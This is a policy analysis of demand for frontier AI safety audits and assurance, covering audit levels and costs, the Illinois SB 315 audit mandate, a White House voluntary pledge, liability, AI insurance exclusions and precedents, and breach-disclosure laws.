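The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 its authors considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but said both dates were uncertain.

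At these prices, $5 million per developer is probably generous for now. Six level 1 audits at $450,000 each would bring in $2.7 million a year, and six level 2 audits at $1 million each, $6 million. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, but even at three times the estimated cost, the level 2 audits would bring in only $18 million a year.

Audits at the higher levels would bring in more money but require a different customer. In the paper, level 3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Developers might still bear the cost, for example by paying into a common fund that hires the auditors. An audit firm would then have to persuade whoever ran the fund to hire it, and a developer could no longer choose its auditor.

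A lack of agreed criteria may hold the market back as much as the shortage of auditors. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but frontier AI has no generally accepted rules that are specific enough to audit against. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and reasonably disagree about whether its safeguards are good enough.

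### What customers would not pay for

Brundage and colleagues expect some voluntary demand. An audit can reveal a problem before it becomes an expensive incident and help a developer sell to government agencies and cautious companies. A hundred banks could rely on one audit of a model instead of each trying to test it. If each bank would otherwise spend $100,000 on its own tests, a $1 million audit could save the group up to $9 million.

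However, the paper gives several reasons why the market alone would not lead every developer to buy an audit. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not focus on selling to businesses, so they have few customers to reassure. Others may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners. Customers and investors may also have less influence over companies that do not expect to make a profit for years. And none of these parties has to pay for all the harm to outsiders.

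A careful developer that voluntarily buys an audit has an expense that its less careful rivals avoid. If one of those rivals causes a disaster, customers may lose confidence in the whole industry, including the developer that paid for an audit. This is an argument for having every frontier developer audited.

The paper recommends that governments start by requiring audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would miss developers that sell nothing to governments. The paper considers a legal mandate as a further step but does not settle on a design, partly because a bad one could burden developers without making anyone safer. That caution seems right, given how little New York's mandate achieved.

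Voluntary demand is harder to judge. The paper's arguments resemble those for voluntary audits of American companies before 1933. Those audits took more than thirty years to spread, even though lenders and shareholders had an obvious reason to read a company's accounts. A business choosing between two AI models may care much more about price and quality than about whether either developer could lose control of an internal system.

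### Laws that ask only for a description

California and New York regulate large frontier developers without requiring them to hire an auditor. Both states' laws require a developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to assess them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer that wants little outside assessment can presumably say so and still comply.

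Firms hoping to sell audits lost a possible mandate in both New York and California. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required yearly independent audits, but legislators removed the clause before the bill became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that also would have required audits, and the state later passed a less demanding law, SB 53, without that requirement.

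The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign agree to have qualified outside evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks, in addition to testing those models themselves. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

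The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, because a shortage could otherwise block a release. But it also gives developers less reason to train or finance new evaluators. The code also doesn't require a full audit of the company, so it creates more demand for model tests than for the higher levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

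### Illinois requires a yearly audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies.

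The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

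The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of the documents it publishes. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These terms resolve the problem of consent fairly well, because the law requires the developer to admit an auditor but lets it choose which one.

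The audit is narrower than the ones Brundage and colleagues want. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, and examines its internal controls. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer decides how strict to be about most of them, so a company with weak rules could follow them and still receive a good report.

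Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that cared only about the fine would rather pay it than buy a $5 million audit, even if it were certain to be caught. It would buy a $450,000 audit only if the chance of receiving the full first fine exceeded 45%.

A developer that failed to file a report would probably be caught, because the attorney general will be expecting one from each of a few well-known companies. A missing report would also embarrass the developer in front of its customers. Most covered developers will therefore probably comply, but the fines give them little reason to choose an expensive audit over a cheap one.

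A mandate might not bring in much commercial revenue. The law allows developers to pay their auditors but doesn't require it, so a donation-funded non-profit could presumably do the work for free if it met the other conditions. But METR or its donors might well object to using donations to help some of the world's richest companies comply with the law, and a non-profit would need many more staff to audit every covered company each year.

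The revenue threshold in Illinois's mandate spares small firms a heavy cost, but it also excludes a well-funded laboratory that has not started selling its models. Brundage and colleagues used such a company to show why customers can't discipline every developer. The mandate therefore misses some of the firms for which the case for a mandate is strongest. The computing threshold could similarly miss a developer that finds a way to train a dangerous model with fewer calculations.

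DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the three state laws are very similar apart from the audit duty, so other states could copy it fairly easily. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider move from disclosure to independent verification. But one state is weak evidence of a trend, especially as the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. An audit firm that hires staff for January 2028 takes the same kind of risk as the assessors who prepared for the Pentagon's programme.

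### Licences or a register

Congress could replace the state rules with national ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included a subtitle on independent verification. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require verifiers to have a licence, while a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would only require evaluators to register.

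Politico published Anthropic's draft in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it too weak. The draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's proposal had become law by early December.

Licensing would help buyers who can't judge an audit for themselves, because they would know that someone had checked the assessor. But new firms can't enter the market until officials approve them. The Pentagon's programme shows how serious that delay can be, although it had to serve tens of thousands of contractors. Three licensed firms that could each complete two audits a year would be enough to audit six frontier developers annually.

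A register lets more firms enter quickly, which matters while nobody knows which methods work best. But if firms only have to fill in a form, registration is weak evidence of competence, and a developer could choose the least demanding firm on the list. New York's bias audits, which don't require a licensed auditor, had a similar weakness.

The case for licensing looks stronger in such a small market than it would for ordinary business software, because officials would have few firms to examine and one bad audit could affect millions of people. They would have to write the conditions carefully, though, since a rule against ever having owned shares in a developer could exclude many of the people best able to spot a problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors can't hold shares in the company they audit, while other specialists must disclose theirs.

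Congress's choice of rule would affect audit sales in Illinois. Under the state law, as worded before it was signed, a developer could comply by following a federal rule whose audit requirements were at least substantially equivalent. That would move the demand for audits to the federal scheme without reducing it. A federal law that simply overrode the state's could remove the demand.

### A pledge with a deadline

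The White House meanwhile chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that included independent audits and stronger internal controls. xAI is part of SpaceX, which later statements name as the signatory. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The agreement's status is uncertain, and Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

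The accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. A four-week test of one chatbot and a year-long examination of the whole company might both satisfy the accord.

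The original plan had no dates. On 3 December the White House said each company had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

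The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The published deadlines don't cover releasing the results either. Early reports didn't name any auditors appointed by the six.

A promise with a deadline can have some of the force of a mandate. There are only six companies, so journalists can ask each of them in January whether it has hired an auditor. The government can't fine a company under the accord, but it can respond in other ways, such as by favoring other companies when it next buys AI. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to risk that to save the price of an audit.

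Developers can keep this promise while spending very little. If each of the six companies signed a $100,000 contract for a small review, all would have kept the promise, but auditors would have earned only $600,000 in total, one-fiftieth of the $30 million market. Nothing in the published deadlines gives a developer a reason to spend the other $4.9 million of its $5 million share. Visa's deadlines for large merchants worked better because they came with a detailed standard and the threat of fines.

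The pledge will therefore probably get developers to hire an auditor, but not to obtain a thorough audit. Publishing the auditors' names, the scope of their work and a date for their reports would make the pledge considerably stronger without a new law. Journalists and customers could then compare the companies, and developers would find it harder to hide a superficial review.

The pledge may still help the market get started, because it comes a year before the audits in Illinois. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A company could use its new auditor for the trial in 2027 and keep the same firm for the compulsory audit in 2028. The auditor would then have some reason to hire specialists and build secure facilities, since it could expect at least two years of work from that customer.

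## Liability and insurance

A mandate creates customers for auditors by ordering firms to hire them, whereas liability law requires firms to pay for the harm they cause but lets them decide how to prevent it. Insurance can lead firms to buy safety tools and assurance, but only if courts make firms pay for harm and firms insure against those payments. Insurers must also be able to find out which customers take precautions, and then charge those customers less or refuse to cover the rest. Firms will then buy the precautions to get better terms.

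### From a lawsuit to a purchase

Suppose a firm's AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing other people a $10 million loss. A control that costs $50,000 a year cuts the chance to 1.2%, which reduces the expected loss by $80,000 a year. A firm that would have to pay the full $10 million should buy the control even without insurance.

A firm with only $3 million to lose would go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid, so lawyers call it judgment-proof. The control would reduce the firm's own expected loss by 0.8% of $3 million, or $24,000, which is less than the control's $50,000 price, so the firm doesn't buy it. Insurance could solve this problem if the firm held $10 million of cover at a price that reflected its risk. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the control would then cut the firm's premium from $200,000 to $120,000, and the $80,000 saving would exceed the price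 of the control.

However, this firm has little reason to buy so much cover. Its own expected loss is $60,000 a year, so most of a $200,000 premium would go towards protecting other people. A customer or a legislature usually has to require it.

Insurance can also make firms less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A rich firm that would have bought the control to protect its own $10 million may not bother once an insurer bears the loss. To keep the firm's incentive, the insurer has to base the premium on whether the firm has the control, which it may not know. If the insurer is unsure and offers only half of the $80,000 discount that the control deserves, the firm won't spend $50,000 on the control to save $40,000. A $20,000 inspection that confirmed the control was in place would be worthwhile, because the control and the inspection together cost $70,000 and save $80,000.

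Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Insurers have both succeeded and failed at this in the past. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance.

### Boilers and electrical goods

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than a thousand people. It sold insurance and regular inspections together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and the company could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. Boiler insurers often spent more on inspections than on claims, so their customers were largely paying for a safety service.

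Conditions were unusually good for boiler insurance. An explosion often destroyed the owner's own factory, so owners wanted insurance even if they wouldn't be liable to anyone else. Inspectors could see many of the faults that caused explosions. An explosion in Boston also didn't affect boilers in Chicago, so the company rarely faced many large claims at once.

Boilers did become safer, but partly because of better steel, an engineering code published in 1915 and state inspection laws. Many states accepted inspections by insurers' staff, so these laws added to the demand for inspections that insurance had already created.

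Insurers dealt with the risks of electricity by testing products instead of visiting each building. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894. An insurer that paid for its own tests of wires and switches would also have helped its rivals, so insurers had good reason to share the cost. Manufacturers later paid UL to test their products and let them use its label. UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of the laboratory, had revenue of about $2.7 billion in 2023.

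Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is probably the best precedent for firms that hope to sell AI testing, but insurers did not create all of the demand for its testing. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments turned its model codes into law. Builders and shops then had their own reasons to insist on tested products.

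### What cyber insurers asked for

Insurers have sold cover for hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s, but for much of that time many knew little about their customers' security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined American insurers' filings and found that some set premiums based on a firm's revenue or assets without considering its security controls.

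Ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, made this approach too expensive. As claims rose in 2020, insurers began to require multi-factor login, in which a user gives a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. By the end of 2021, this was a common condition of cover. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2021, so customers could find few insurers with looser requirements.

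Insurers mostly relied on customers' own statements about their security. In 2022, Travelers sued International Control Services, a manufacturer that had filed a claim after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the firm had stated on its application that it used multi-factor login widely, when it used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Checking such statements only after a claim may lead companies to buy login software, but it creates no work for outside assessors.

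It is also unclear how well insurers knew which controls reduce losses. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Firms that had "hardened" their computers, by tightening settings and switching off unneeded functions, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Firms with multi-factor login were only 1.4 times less likely, and the company said multi-factor login worked properly only when firms used it everywhere that mattered.

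Researchers at Microsoft found in the same year that multi-factor login cut the risk of a break-in to its customers' accounts by more than 99%. Both results could be right, because a thief who can't use a stolen password may still get in through a server with an unpatched flaw. But neither study was an experiment, and firms that harden their computers probably take other sensible precautions too. Insurers seem to have made a reasonable control a standard requirement before they had good evidence of how much it would reduce claims.

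Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reach a harsher verdict in a 2025 study summarised by CSIS. They conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers safer, enforced shallow requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. The requirement to use multi-factor authentication is a partial exception. It suggests that insurers can greatly increase sales of safety tools when losses are high and cover is scarce, while buying little third-party assurance themselves.

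### Who pays when AI causes harm

Liability and insurance create demand for AI assurance only if someone can make firms pay for harm. The EU has strengthened its law on defective products but dropped a second proposed law that would have helped people harmed by AI. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses, which gives makers more reason to keep good test records.

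The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data. It does not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software, or a firm that loses money through a chatbot's bad advice. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the revision keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made claims that require proof of fault easier to win, partly by letting courts presume in some circumstances that the fault caused the harm. Without it, these claims still depend on each EU country's own law.

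American courts are working out liability rules for AI case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot, over her son's suicide. The judge allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide have brought a similar case against OpenAI.

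The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if vendors can be liable to rejected applicants, they have a reason to pay for bias audits even when employers don't ask for them.

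Contracts shift much of the cost of AI failures from developers to their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that pays $100,000 a year could therefore recover at most 1% of a $10 million loss. Developers make an exception for copyright claims. These terms give customers, who can't repair the model, a stronger reason than developers have to buy filters and monitors. The terms don't bind injured third parties, who never signed them.

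AI agents make it harder to show that anyone was at fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) imagines a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not ask for the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general tool with many lawful uses. If courts accept both defences, neither the user nor the developer has much need for insurance against such claims.

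### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Ordinary business insurance policies have mostly covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers collected no extra premium for the risk, and many now want to exclude it from their policies.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and "advertising injury", such as libel, when a claim arises from generative AI. Of two narrower versions, one removes cover only for advertising injury and the other only for harm from products and completed work. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone,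 according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the Big "I", an American insurance agents' association.

It is hard to tell how many customers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted 4,078 state-level exclusion records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. These records are regulatory filings, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 of them. AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought that insurers' actual use of exclusions would become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

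Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* finds that cyber policies are still the most stable source of cover, while several insurers have added broad AI exclusions to policies for directors' liability and employment claims. The law firm warns that a single failure could be left uncovered by any of a company's policies. Some British insurers are adding AI cover instead. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September.

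When a policy excludes AI losses, the firm bears them itself. The rich firm in the example then has the full $80,000 incentive to buy the control, so exclusions could increase sales of safety tools to large companies. The firm with $3 million still won't buy it. Neither firm has to prove anything to an insurer, and exclusions treat careful and careless firms alike. A builder who uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a claim on that job, however well the software had been tested. Exclusions therefore create demand for assurance only if they lead firms to a specialist insurer that asks for evidence.

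### Policies that come with a test

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018. It agrees on a standard with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. The policy depends on testing because the measured performance determines whether Munich Re owes anything. Munich Re itself evaluated one AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance.

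Armilla, a specialist that sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover per customer for poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations. Dawson and Wahl (2026), who work at Armilla, say in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that the company uses outside tests and certificates, including ISO/IEC 42001, when it decides on cover and price. An insurer should learn less about a particular chatbot from that certificate than from a direct test.

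AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, tied to AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests. In August 2026 the coding platform Lovable obtained AIUC-1 certification, with insurance through the Lloyd's of London market. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, argues that this creates real accountability because somebody has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. That would partly address the worry about AIUC's conflicting roles, but AIUC would still have a reason to be lenient if Lloyd's insurers pay the claims while AIUC earns fees for each certificate and policy.

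Other sellers compete by scrutinizing customers less. Testudo, which launched its AI policy in January 2026, promised cover without invasive, time-consuming audits, according to Big "I". Many customers would surely prefer that, but Schwarcz and Wolff blame this kind of competition for the weakness of cyber insurance.

Insurers may not be able to afford a proper test for small policies. An insurer that spends a tenth of each premium on checks has $20,000 to check a customer that pays $200,000, but only $500 for one that pays $5,000. The small customer will get a questionnaire unless testing becomes very cheap.

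*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why these checks matter to the insured firm's clients. A competent firm can promise compensation for AI errors more cheaply than a careless one because it expects to pay less often, so a large promise can signal competence. If an insurer backs the promise and charges both firms the same premium, the insured part costs them the same and no longer distinguishes them.

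In the model, the range of job sizes for which a promise can separate competent firms from careless ones grows in proportion to W + (1 + λ)qK, where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's capital, λ is the insurer's markup, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how competent the firm is. With $3 million of the firm's own money, $50 million from the insurer and no markup, the total is $3 million without an audit and $28 million with an audit that works half the time. Bauer's model concerns professional firms whose staff catch AI errors, and it is theoretical and uses no market data. Still, it gives clients a good reason to ask how an insurer checked a firm, as well as how much cover the firm has.

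### Who wants AI cover?

Insurers' best evidence of demand comes from their customers' contracts. Dawson (2026) reports in *Covering AI* that large companies now require AI suppliers to insure against bias, false output and copyright claims, often for more than 10 million per claim. One supplier, a video-generation platform with about $200 million in revenue, had to show that it was insured against claims of copyright infringement and discrimination. Some contracts also give the customer access to the supplier's systems and testing programmes until two years after the contract ends.

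Such a clause could lead the firm with $3 million to buy $10 million of cover, and an insurer that checked for the control could then lead the firm to buy that too. Dawson works for Armilla, which sells the cover that these contracts require, and he doesn't say how many such contracts he has seen. But he quotes a clause from a Fortune 100 company's supplier contract, which is stronger evidence than a seller's general statement that demand is growing.

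The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% were interested in cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance to get it, according to Carrier Management, a trade magazine. Among firms with fewer than 20 people, less than 40% would pay that much extra.

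The survey supports insurers' claims that companies are interested, but respondents could express interest without paying a premium. The survey also measures demand for insurance, which could grow without creating work for assessors if insurers follow Testudo's approach.

The keenest buyers were heavy users of AI and firms that had already had serious incidents, which may be the most useful finding. Suppose half of all firms have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart would have to charge everyone $200,000 a year to break even. Many of the safer firms, whose expected loss is $100,000, would refuse, leaving the insurer mostly with customers whose expected loss is $300,000 each. This is adverse selection, the lemons problem with the insurer as the uninformed party. It gives the insurer a reason to pay for a test that distinguishes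 the two groups, even if the test doesn't make anyone safer.

Insurers don't seem to have this information yet. CSIS reports that when the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, most answers rested on opinion instead of data, and insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions, but underwriters appear too confident.

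### Can insurers police a catastrophe?

Supporters of using insurers as private regulators argue that insurers can act faster than legislatures, can change their terms as they learn, and will lose money if they choose bad rules. A firm that ignores a vague law might still obey an insurer if the firm's customers won't buy from uninsured suppliers.

The main objection is that some AI losses could be too large and too closely connected to insure. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it will pay about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it will pay nothing in most years but $1 billion in about one year in 100. The average is the same, but an insurer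 holding $50 million could not pay the $1 billion in claims.

The size of a typical loss is also hard to estimate. False information from a chatbot cost Air Canada C$812, while Google faces a $110 million claim over false statements in its AI search summaries. The Geneva Association judged that generative AI fails three of the nine traditional tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider, and cover the rest. They also suggest basing premiums on tests of current systems, since past claims go out of date quickly. This approach seems reasonable for losses from a company's faulty chatbot, but it leaves catastrophic losses for someone else to cover. The record of cyber insurance also gives some reason to doubt that insurers will do the testing.

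Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before by paying losses above a certain level. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for AI, but points out that a nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred known reactors, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated firms. Officials would struggle to decide which losses qualified for government payment. Firms and insurers might also take less care if they expected the government to pay.

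Even a willing insurer has little reason to prevent damage beyond its policy limit. In the earlier example, a $5 million audit of a frontier developer cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer with $50 million at stake would save $50,000 a year from that audit. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks, so its insurers would save $300,000 between them. Insurers would save enough to pay for the audit only if the limit reached $5 billion. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but AIUC's staff led the work and would gain from such a market.

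Trout concludes that insurance could work well for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but that the necessary cover probably won't appear by itself. He proposes legally requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, would not meet the requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which would keep the risk within the company and bring in no outside inspector.

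A mutual would face the same limits on money and knowledge as any other insurer, and a handful of developers might not be able to fund $5 billion of cover without help. They would also have to disclose some secrets to an insurer partly owned by their rivals. But each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. The mutual could also hire the auditors itself, which would meet Brundage and colleagues' condition that someone other than the audited company pays for the audit.

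## Incidents and the duty to disclose them

Many of those polled at the Glasgow workshop expected greater transparency, including reports of AI incidents, to raise demand for assurance. This is plausible because a firm that hears of an accident may decide that it underestimated its own risk. The $50,000 control in the insurance example cuts the chance of a $10 million loss by two-fifths. A firm that puts its yearly risk at 0.5% expects the control to save $20,000 and doesn't buy it. If a rival's accident raises that estimate to 2%, the expected saving becomes $80,000 and the firm buys. Its estimate may drift back to 0.5% after two years without an accident, and the firm will then cancel.

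An accident can also lead a firm to buy a control that it would have bought later anyway. A firm that starts paying in 2026 instead of 2029 gives the seller an extra $150,000, but by 2029 the seller has no more customers than it would have had without the accident.

### Three routes from an accident to a purchase

A firm that has an accident may spend more to prevent another, and so may similar firms that could be next. Lawmakers, insurers and customers may also change what they require, as cyber insurers did when they began requiring multi-factor login after the ransomware losses of 2020.

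Researchers can measure how victims respond to an accident by comparing them, before and after it, with similar firms that had none. This understates the effect if the accident also alarmed the similar firms. Measuring the effect on rivals therefore requires a different comparison group, for example firms in an industry that the accident barely concerns. The effect of a rule change should appear later, when the rule takes effect, and among all the firms it covers. If the accident only made victims buy sooner, the gap between them and other firms should close within a few years as the others catch up.

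Sellers of AI safety and assurance products probably gain most from a change of rules, because even a firm that has forgotten an accident has to renew a certificate that its customers demand.

### The first breach-notification law

If a victim keeps an accident secret, nobody else can react to it. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell customers when someone might have obtained their personal data, and it took effect in July 2003. The state passed it partly because hackers had broken into a data centre that held records on state officials, including legislators, and its managers had not told those officials for two months. By 2018 every state had a notification law.

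Supporters of breach disclosure laws hoped that people would protect themselves once they knew, and that embarrassment would make firms more careful. A study by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues gives the first hope some support, finding that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. The hope that embarrassment would change firms depends on somebody punishing them. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no loss of revenue at 302 stores of an American retailer that had disclosed a breach. Molitor, in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, studied a hospitality company that lost more than 380 million customer records. Its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

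### Did firms update their servers?

Murciano-Goroff tested whether California's disclosure law made firms more careful in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019). He used an archive of old web pages to find which version of web server software, the program that delivers a website, each company ran each month. Updates often fix security flaws, so a firm running an old version is probably neglecting its security.

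His main comparison covers about 14,000 company websites that ran Apache, a free server program, in the early 2000s. He chose businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, because one in Ohio would rarely hold data on Californians and so would rarely have the new duty. He then asked whether firms based in California moved to newer software more than firms elsewhere did after the law passed.

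The law led firms to run server software that was about a third of a month newer. The average firm's software was about 19 months old, so this was a reduction in age of roughly 1.7%. Some firms hid their version number, and if all of them were running the latest version, the effect would rise to 2.7%. The effect was larger at firms with more than 250 employees, whose software was newer by about a month and a half, or nearly 8%. Murciano-Goroff found no detectable change among firms using Microsoft's server, although his records for them showed only major versions.

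Firms with older software were also more likely to suffer a publicised hack. Taken at face value, his estimates imply that software a third of a month newer would cut the odds of such a hack by about 0.3%. The law's effect may be larger, because some firms outside California had Californian customers and may have updated too. It could also be smaller, because only one state had changed its law, so the data can't separate the law's effect from anything else that affected Californian firms at the time. Apache was free, so the study measures how well firms kept their software up to date rather than product sales.

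Firms responded much more visibly to the announcement of a security flaw in Apache in July 2002. Many, inside and outside California, updated at once. They knew exactly what was wrong and how to fix it. Companies often can't learn either of these things from a letter disclosing that another company has lost customers' data.

Disclosure laws can be more useful to sellers when they favour a particular product. Many states excused firms from notifying customers if the stolen data was encrypted, so sellers of encryption could offer firms a way to avoid an embarrassing disclosure. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that firms in states with this exemption encrypted more of their data.

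The wider evidence on these laws is mixed. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that firms became more likely to increase security investment after their states passed the laws, while *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* finds no systematic fall in breaches. Both could be right if the extra spending prevented few breaches, or if firms began to report breaches they would once have hidden.

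Like a discrimination law, a duty to report accidents can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a $50,000 monitor would prevent $80,000 of losses but would also reveal an incident that the firm would have to disclose, at a cost of $40,000 in lost business. A firm that cares only about money wouldn't buy the monitor, because doing so would leave it $10,000 worse off.

### What victims and similar firms did

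Ransomware attacks are a fairly good test of what organisations buy after an incident. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that disclosed attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018 both groups averaged about 2.4 security products. By 2022 the victims averaged 6.5 and the others 5.1.

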